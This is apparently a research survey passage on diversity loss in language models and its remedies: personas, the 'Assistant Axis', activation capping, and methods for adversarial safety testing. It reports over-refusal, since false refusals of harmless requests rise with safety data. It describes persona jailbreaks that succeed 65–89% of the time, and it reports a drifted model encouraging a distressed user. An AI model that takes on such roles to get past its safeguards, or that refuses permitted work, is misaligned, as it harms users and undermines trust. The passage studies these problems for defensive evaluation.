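To check whether a persona's content matters, Moon and colleagues replaced its content words with invented ones. The model copied some of these into its answers, as in "shield from nasnorn rain". The researchers deleted the invented words from the answers before measuring diversity, because unfamiliar words would have inflated the distances.

The remaining uses were slightly more original than those from random real personas and covered more categories per valid use. So part of a persona's benefit seems not to depend on who the persona is. Unusual text of any kind may move a model away from its typical answers, as random words did in Agrawal and Goyal's experiment.

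However, only 69% of the uses were valid with gibberish, compared with 99% with random personas, and having fewer valid uses tends to raise the number of categories per use. On the Infinity-Chat requests, just 12% of the responses were valid. Meaningful content seems to matter mainly because it keeps the answers usable. On the unrelated-words test that Schapiro and colleagues used, neither kind of persona made much difference. The average score was 89.1 without a persona, 89.2 with gibberish and 89.5 with evolved personas.

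### Ordinary people and famous founders

Even the evolved personas gave much less varied answers than people did. For the three objects with human data, people's answers contained 0.74 categories per valid use, compared with 0.41 for the evolved personas. But *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports an experiment on product ideas in which personas closed the gap completely. In that experiment, 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each proposed ten fitness products.

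Deng and colleagues labelled each idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, then counted the distinct combinations. They distrusted embeddings because the similarity score was higher for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope (0.71) than for two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit (0.37). People produced 208 combinations, and GPT-4o without personas produced 89. Personas of creative fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founder of the clothing company Lululemon, raised GPT-4o's total to 164. Ordinary personas drawn at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208.

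Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona cues the model to start from a different part of its knowledge. Famous founders often appear together in training text, so personas based on them lead to similar ideas. The advantage of ordinary personas was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. But that model needed personas more, because without them its first ideas were even less varied than GPT-4o's.

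A persona also makes the ideas within a session more alike, because it stays in the prompt and steers each new idea towards the same themes. This effect was smaller when the model first listed short titles, then revised them to be more different, and only then wrote out the ideas. Combined with ordinary personas, this method produced more varied ideas than people did. A publisher who wants ten different bedtime stories would therefore do better to use a different persona for each than a grandmother persona for all ten.

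The personas may not need long descriptions. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* that personas made models' vocabulary more varied, especially in larger models, but that detailed descriptions added little further variety.

None of these measures distinguishes a fresh perspective from a stereotype. If a retired officer always suggests military uses and a gardener always suggests flowerpots, their answers count as diverse even though anyone could predict them from the personas.

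### The Assistant as a persona

A model that has been through post-training already has a default persona, the helpful Assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.
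3. A second model identified the responses that took on the role, and the researchers averaged their activations to get a vector for each role.
4. They also averaged the activations of responses the model gave as itself.
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for the model as itself.

The result is the Assistant Axis, a direction they calculated in the same way as a steering vector. They also searched for the direction along which the role vectors differed most, and found a similar one in all three models. The default Assistant, consultants, reviewers and evaluators lie towards one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other.

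Steering along the axis changes how fully a model takes on a role. When prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model called Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

### Drift during a conversation

A conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. They had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved it furthest, so creative writing can cause drift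 even though writing help generally did not.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found something similar in two smaller models. They identified features (directions in a model's activations with recognisable effects) that switch the model into immersive role-play. Strong emotion from a user sometimes activated these features in ordinary conversation, immediately in a Gemma model and over several turns in a Llama model.

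To test whether distance from the Assistant leads to harm, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

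A persona that makes stories gentler could therefore weaken a model's safety training. Bards were among the five roles furthest from the Assistant in two of the three models, and a storytelling grandmother may resemble them in some ways. Developers who add such a persona should test the tone of the stories and retest the model's refusals.

### Activation capping

Activation capping limits drift by keeping each token's position on the axis from falling below a minimum, τ. It is the shift-to-target method from the previous section with the target set at the boundary, so tokens below τ move up to τ and the rest stay put. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this kind of minimum a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

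Lu and colleagues set τ near the average position of the Assistant's own responses. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, because capping a single layer had too little effect. They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that assigned a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with at most 4.5% when they asked the same questions without a persona.

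Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The starting rates were so high that roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks still succeeded. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

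None of the four benchmarks measures role-play, creative writing or diversity, where a loss seems most likely. The poet, trickster and ghost personas are far from the Assistant, as are traits such as "dramatic" and "subversive". When the researchers steered a base version of Llama towards the Assistant, the model described itself as creative or curious less often.

The closest evidence on role-play is a single conversation in which Qwen was prompted to play a broker of insider-trading tips. With capping, Qwen still took the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. That is the right response to a jailbreak, but a novelist who wanted a villain would not have got one. Running the alternative uses task and a set of story prompts with and without capping would show how much capping reduces variety.

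### Convincing villains

Models play villains less convincingly than heroes. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang et al., 2025) tested 18 model versions on 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model deducted points for out-of-character behaviour according to its severity. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed characters and egoists, so the step to selfishness seems to be harder for models than the further step to outright malice.

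Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and point out that hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains lost the most points. But loyal heroes lost slightly more points than cruel villains (3.43 against 3.33), which fits this explanation less well. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, so models may have had less exposure to them. Separating these causes would require comparing the same model before and after safety training.

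The study scored fidelity, and Lu and colleagues' jailbreak tests scored harm. Neither scored both, so neither can show whether the models that play villains best are also the easiest to misuse. Answering that would require scoring the same responses for both, with some requests that need only a convincing character and others that use the character to obtain dangerous information.

### Letting a character speak as its author would write

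Yi and colleagues want developers to train models to tell harmful content from fictional malice. One argument for this is that a less convincing villain isn't necessarily a safer one. In a scene where two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, GLM-4.6, which had the highest score for villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, which was less faithful to the characters and more violent. In a bedtime story, a wolf that flatters Little Red Riding Hood is a better character than one that roars at her, and probably less frightening. Readers also attribute a villain's lies to the villain, so a deceitful character need not deceive them.

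A model playing a persona could be held to the standard of what an author would write. The main argument against this standard is that some text does the same harm whoever says it. Instructions for a ransomware attack work just as well when a fictional hacker recites them, and the success of persona jailbreaks shows how easily a role can disguise a harmful request. But the standard already excludes most of this material. A novelist can make a poisoner menacing without giving the dose, and a model could likewise write the scene while refusing to give the recipe.

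A harder objection is that there may be no author controlling the character. Danilov and colleagues found that features which produce Assistant-like behaviour stayed partly active when Gemma played a role, but in the middle and later layers they examined, none of these features were active when it wrote a story. Asking for a story instead of a role-play may therefore not keep a responsible narrator in charge. However, this evidence comes mainly from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the absence of these features doesn't show that its stories were harmful.

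The case for freedom is also much weaker when the user talks to the character directly. A manipulative character in a novel can be as convincing as the author likes because it manipulates only other characters, but in a chat it would be manipulating the user. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, Llama drifted from the Assistant persona and encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind, even though it wasn't playing a villain. Companion products have failed in similar ways with real users.

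## Comparisons across training stages

Post-training gives a model its Assistant persona and teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and many researchers also blame it for repetitive output. Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same requests to see at which stage the output becomes less varied.

Early studies had fewer stages to compare. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity less than reinforcement learning from human feedback did, according to the summary in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compared base models with post-trained ones on marketing tasks, such as inventing customers and writing product reviews. It suggested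 using base models where creativity matters most and post-trained models where safety and consistency matter more.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose weights and training data are public. Its developers had taken the same base model along three routes:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples from two other models, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning.
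- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, with fine-tuning data from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each checkpoint wrote 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories. The table gives the change in mean pairwise embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

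| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The two models therefore lost variety at different stages, although they were trained with the same sequence of methods. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early drop to its two teachers, whose answers covered a narrow range, and advise developers to draw on more sources. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its −38% is a partial recovery from −62%. Both models also ended with nearly the same variety, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that broader data may slow the loss without changing the final level.

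Fine-tuning on text from several models instead of one may also affect safety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on text from one model or several and then asked them harmful questions. Text from a single source carried more risk of harmful answers for a small model, but more diverse text carried more risk for a 70-billion-parameter model.

RL-Zero kept most of the base model's diversity but gained little in quality. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. RL-Zero may have stayed diverse partly because training changed it so little. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the target distribution of reinforcement learning can be narrow, but a model that has changed little is still far from that target. Diversity also depended on the reward, as variants rewarded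 for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%.

Variety and quality conflicted most in story writing. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories by the Vendi score, while the final Think and Instruct models' stories were equivalent to about 2.6. But a language model judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons.

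A base model is easy to beat at stories, however. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* left the Olmo 3 base model out of its tests because the model didn't write coherent stories. The study tested the later Instruct checkpoints and seven other models. Software compared a reference story with two others written from the same prompt and picked the closer one. When one of the two had the same writer as the reference, the software picked it 62.6% of the time if the writer was the fine-tuned Olmo checkpoint, the lowest rate of any model, and 30.8% of the time if the writer was a person. The checkpoints after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning repeated themselves more, which fits the later losses on the Instruct route.

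### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct outputs alone. For example, if post-training lowers the average distance between outputs from 0.30 to 0.10 overall and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct outputs, the total loss is 0.20 and the loss among correct outputs is 0.10. Half of the total loss is then a narrowing of correct outputs, and the other half comes from errors the model no longer makes.

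The share of real narrowing ranged from 83% on the instruction-following test to under 10% on one set of programming problems, with mathematics at 57% to 64%. These percentages are approximate because the distance among correct outputs can be calculated only for prompts that a model answers correctly at least twice, which for a weak model are probably the easier ones.

Developers often have a model solve a problem several times and take the most common answer. Narrowing among correct answers makes this kind of voting less useful. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly always the same. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because it favours errors that a model makes consistently.

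Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't measure how much of the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 was desirable. Some of the base model's stories probably counted as distinct because they were incoherent.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the rise in the stories' n-gram score to the trained models expressing much the same content in many different words. But the base model's score was very low, which suggests that its text was repetitive. They ran every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0, and base models tend to get stuck in loops at low temperatures. Some of the rise may therefore have come from the loops disappearing. At the recommended temperature, the base model's stories might also have been more varied, which would make the loss of variety after training larger.

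On a third measure, software that detects contradictions still classified the trained models' stories as logically distinct from one another. But stories can contradict each other about who did what and still have similar themes and moods.

### Agreement between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 70 finished models instead of following one through training. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 real user requests from Infinity-Chat. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

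These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used responses from 43 of the models to measure how similar two answers are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. The survey's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

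Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a plot of metaphors about time, which seems to show two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in the original data, 90.2% of the responses compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. The rest were spread across many rarer comparisons. The responses are more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but the rarer comparisons matter because a change in the prompt or sampling could make them more common.

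People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to the same requests, so their study doesn't show whether people vary more than models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most submissions came from language models. Researchers have compared people and models on short stories, and the people's stories vary much more.

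A survey of finished models can't show which stage of training made them alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data or train on text from each other's models, but leave the question to later work.

### How much of the loss is due to safety

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports that researchers widely attribute homogenised output to safety-driven post-training. But most of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after all of post-training, which also teaches them to follow instructions, adopt a format and write in a style that raters like. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that homogenisation is itself a safety problem, and calls the question of how to make models safe without it "understudied".

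Some of the Olmo 3 losses are hard to attribute to safety. After fine-tuning, Think kept only 36% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics, where few requests call for refusal. Alternative explanations include narrow teachers and typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as human raters' preference for familiar text. If raters choose the bedtime story that resembles ones they know, preference optimisation will make such stories more likely even when every candidate is equally safe.

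Some narrowing happens without any post-training. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It fell in base models as the text grew longer, and post-training also lowered it sharply near the start of an answer. When Yang replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again, in both base and post-trained models.

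Safety could still matter more for stories than for arithmetic. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models by four developers, using simple requests such as "Tell me a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26%, and 88% contained at least one of 11 such words. These words are rare in novels and on the web, and only 3.8% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of them. That share rises from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

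Many of the other stories in that data feature copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid these and settle on the safest stories left, such as those about lighthouse keepers. They leave testing this to future work. Raters' preference for familiar, gentle stories might produce the same result even if safety played no part.

#### Experiments on safety training

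No published experiment appears to have changed only a model's safety training and then measured the variety of its harmless stories. Several come close, but each lacks one part of that design.

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, varying the share of safety examples from none to all. They then measured how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "smash" an exam. These false refusals rose from 63% with no safety examples to 84% when safety examples made up 40% of the data, and to 97% when they made up all of it. They also found that replies in safety data are repetitive. In three safety collections, 5% to 15% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 21% in general data.

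A refused request produces no story, so safety training can reduce variety by causing false refusals. But this model refused most of the test requests even without safety examples, so something else caused much of the problem. The total amount of data was also fixed, so each added safety example replaced an ordinary one.

The wording of the refusals explains part of the effect. When *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced the stock refusal sentence in its training data with 15 different phrasings, models answered more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training only on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal sentence, worked better still. The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to decline questions they couldn't answer lost much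 of their general ability, while the reverse order preserved it.

An older example is closer to a loss of variety in ordinary conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed it. Data collection also contributed, because workers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the model saw many bad replies but few examples of an excellent harmless one.

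*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) measured the variety of ordinary text while training against specific faults, including toxicity and the disclosure of personal information. Filtering out bad text reduced diversity somewhat, as did labelling text as good or bad so that the model could later produce only the good kind. Three other methods roughly preserved diversity, though they made the text slightly more repetitive, and none of the methods caused a collapse. This is the best evidence that pursuing a safety goal need not reduce variety much. But the study covers pretraining, not post-training, and it measures the variety of words, which can stay high even as meanings become more alike.

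The missing experiment on safety training and variety is feasible. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) trained two versions of an OpenAI model that differed only in the kind of safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned to give the most helpful safe answer. Generating a few hundred stories with each would show whether the kind of safety training affects variety. To measure how much safety training as a whole reduces variety, researchers could repeat Olmo 3's public post-training but replace the safety examples with ordinary ones.

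### Borrowing variety from the base model

If post-training removes variety, one remedy is to bring back the base model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Ten base-model answers to the same request fell into 8.1 distinct groups on average, compared with 2.6 for the post-trained version. But another model rated the quality of the base model's answers at 1.3 and the post-trained version's at 7.6.

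Their method, BACo, switches between the two models while writing a single answer. One of its rules works like this:

1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token.
2. If the post-trained model's top choice is a function word, such as "and" or "if", that model writes it.
3. Otherwise, if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold, the base model writes the next token.
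4. If neither condition applies, the post-trained model writes it.

Many words could follow "Once upon a time there lived a", so the base model might supply "heron" or "tinker". The post-trained model then keeps the sentence grammatical and the story coherent. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, which increases variety but somewhat lowers quality.

The best version of BACo beat the strongest competing inference-time method (one that leaves training unchanged) by 21.3% on a combined measure of diversity and quality, and human ratings supported the result. BACo needs access to both the base and aligned models, so it can't be used with most commercial chatbots.

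A larger gap is that BACo's evaluation doesn't test its effect on safety. It covers open-ended writing, dialogue, mathematics and instruction-following, but not harmful requests. The base model has no refusal training, and BACo lets it choose the text where many continuations are possible. In the children's story generator, the base model could be choosing what happens when the wolf opens the door.

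### Training a model to give several kinds of answer

Another remedy is to change the training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a reinforcement learning method in which a model answers each request under six system prompts that differ only in a number, such as "You are role 3". The two main parts of the reward are the answer's quality and its distance from the most similar of the other five answers. If the reward used the average distance instead, five identical stories and one odd one would score well.

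An answer receives the diversity reward only if its quality score reaches a threshold:

τ = s_min + α (s_max − s_mean)

where the three s values are the lowest, highest and mean scores of five answers from the original model. If those answers scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4), or 3. Gibberish therefore can't earn a reward for being different. Further penalties discourage long answers and switching languages. Without the quality threshold, diversity rose even higher but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

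For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, the mean embedding distance and the quality of answers changed as follows:

| Test | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat requests | 0.13 | 0.48 | – | – |
| NoveltyBench (open-ended requests) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
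| PreScience (ideas for new papers) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

The largest improvements came with little or no loss of quality, but MoDA barely helped with ideas for new papers. The Infinity-Chat result is less independent than the others because a fifth of the training prompts came from the same collection. With reasoning switched on, the distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

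Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, which is surprising for a method meant to increase variety. Most of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model had done badly.

With the same role prompts, the trained model's answers were 77% further apart than the original model's, so the prompts weren't enough by themselves. Without a role, the trained model gives a single ordinary answer, so a developer can request variety only when it's useful. The 11 tests include TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions, but none checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests under each role.

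### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling doesn't need new training or access to the model's probabilities. The user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and software then draws one from the list. The idea is that a model that always produces the same joke when asked for one may be able to produce many others.

The stated probabilities seem to add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many possible answers and measured what share of those answers they covered. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request to list everything covered 92.8%, while the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of the benefit probably comes from having the earlier answers in context, which helps the model avoid repeating them.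 Deng and colleagues found something similar when they had a model list and revise short titles before writing out its ideas.

These figures show that a post-trained model can still produce answers that it rarely gives when asked for one at a time. They don't measure safety, and a list of short answers is much easier to vary than a set of complete stories.

### Whether changes at inference are enough

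Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone can't repair the collapse. They base this on an experiment in which they prevented Think models from reasoning before answering. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on tasks with checkable answers, but variety didn't recover, apart from a slight increase in stories, where the embedding distance rose by 0.05. The experiment shows that the reasoning format isn't the main cause of the collapse. It doesn't test other changes at inference, and Yun and colleagues increased variety in several models by removing the chat template.

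Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top choice and so allows a higher temperature. Even then, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that the solution had to come from training, but in the current version they treat inference-time methods as an important part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p was a poor test, because its inventors' own human ratings show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

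In one experiment, telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, spread the answers more widely in embedding space. Among answers that could be classified, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers too unclear to classify roughly doubled. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* found that neither higher temperatures nor prompts telling the model what to avoid made stories much more diverse.

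The claim that inference-time methods can't help is therefore too strong, but none has been shown to restore everything that post-training removed. BACo comes closest, and it supports part of Karouzos and colleagues' argument because its extra variety comes from the base model's weights. Lists, personas and reworded prompts help people who can't retrain a model, but they have to be applied to each request. To make variety the default, developers have to build it in during training.

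Developers need to test any remedy for safety as well as diversity. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures attack success rates as well as diversity for its fine-tuning methods. *XTC* (2026) explains why such testing matters for a sampler that sometimes excludes the most likely next tokens. People noticed the added variety in its output and found the text just as fluent, but the sampler could also make spam and disinformation more varied.

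## Adversarial tests of whether a constraint holds

To find out whether a change has weakened a model's safety, developers have people or software try to make the model break its rules. The tests should depend on what the constraint is supposed to guarantee. A grammar, for example, guarantees a story's form but not its content. Researchers have found that enforcing a format can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so developers who add a grammar need to retest the content with the grammar on.

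For a soft constraint, developers can only make a narrower claim, for example that an adult who spends two hours trying to get a gory story will almost never succeed.

### The threat model

A threat model states whom a constraint has to withstand and what counts as breaking it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates mean little because studies leave this unclear. A threat model for the story generator might say:

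- Attackers can type requests, but they can't edit the system prompt or the weights.
- They have two hours and can start any number of conversations, each with up to 20 messages.
- The forbidden outcome is a story that describes an injury in detail.
- Three children's editors judge each story, and the majority decides.

The result of an adversarial test depends on what the attacker can access and how many messages the test includes. People who hold the weights can remove a steering vector or retrain the model, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether data filtering withstands further training. Herbster and colleagues put their hostile instructions in the system prompt, which users of a finished product can't usually edit. The number of messages matters because persona drift can take several turns to develop.

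Researchers need to define the forbidden outcome before the test starts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large earlier study. Models in that study had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack, but many of the prompts weren't harmful. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, and only one of ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A high compliance rate on such prompts reflects the choice of prompts more than the model's safety.

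A vague definition also leads to disputes. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

Under a yes-or-no definition, a growling wolf and a detailed mauling also count as the same failure. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The score for the same output can change as existing tools improve. Help finding Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it then, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it. The Frontier Model Forum,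 an industry body, has proposed a similar rating system, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

Attack success rate can mean the share of single attempts that succeed, but many studies use it for the share of forbidden requests that succeed at least once in several attempts, which is usually much higher. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival's. The 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival method had only one response per request, so the figures don't show which method works better.

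A constraint that withstands every attempt in a test may still break at a low rate. If each attempt has an independent probability p of breaking it, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is just under 1%, so the true rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent attempts, all of which fail.

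Even a low success rate per attempt gives a persistent attacker good odds. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, attackers have succeeded with only 1% of the requests, not 63%. Researchers should therefore report results for each request as well as the average.

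Chouldechova and colleagues had two older Llama models answer 100 harmful requests 49 times each at various sampling settings. On average, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time, except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, more requests succeeded at least once, because many that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance of succeeding on each attempt. Developers who raise the temperature to get more varied stories should therefore repeat the safety test at the new setting, with several attempts per request.

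### Errors by the judge

A test also needs a judge, a person or program that decides whether each output is forbidden. Suppose the true success rate is a, the judge catches a share s of the real failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable outputs. The measured rate is then, on average,

s × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half of the time and a judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. For one system, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable outputs, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable outputs, so the measured rate is 60%. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems.

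False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), members of the research team labelled 600 responses by hand to check an automated judge. The judge's labels matched theirs 89% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the acceptable responses and missed 23.6% of the real failures. With those error rates, a system that really failed 1% of the time would appear to fail 3% of the time, and three-quarters of the flagged outputs would be false alarms. If the real failure rate were 50%, the measured rate would be only 39%.

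Researchers can estimate the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by s − f, but only if they know the judge's error rates for the system they are testing, and those can change a lot. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the output raised the share of failures a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges often did little better than chance on responses to adversarial prompts. When failures are rare, people can read every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. If a judge flags 3% of 300 stories, they read only those nine and the sample.

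### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of prompts is the easiest test to repeat, but it tends to make a system look more robust than it is. Developers can train a model to refuse well-known prompts without making it refuse new ones, and a fixed set doesn't test what happens when people read a refusal and try something else. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that the models blocked nearly all fixed prompts of one kind, and that most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted to the models' responses.

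Adaptation also means that attempts are not independent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a tally of 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 testers, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 26% of the testers ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of the people who made 100 attempts would have succeeded at least once. Some testers probably made few attempts, but people also differ in skill, and someone who finds a method that works can reuse it. The average success rate per attempt therefore exaggerates the danger from most people and understates it from a few.

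The bound for 300 failed attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a test consists of 30 slight variations on each of ten requests, and the variations on each request all succeed or fail together, the test amounts to only ten independent trials. Ten failed trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

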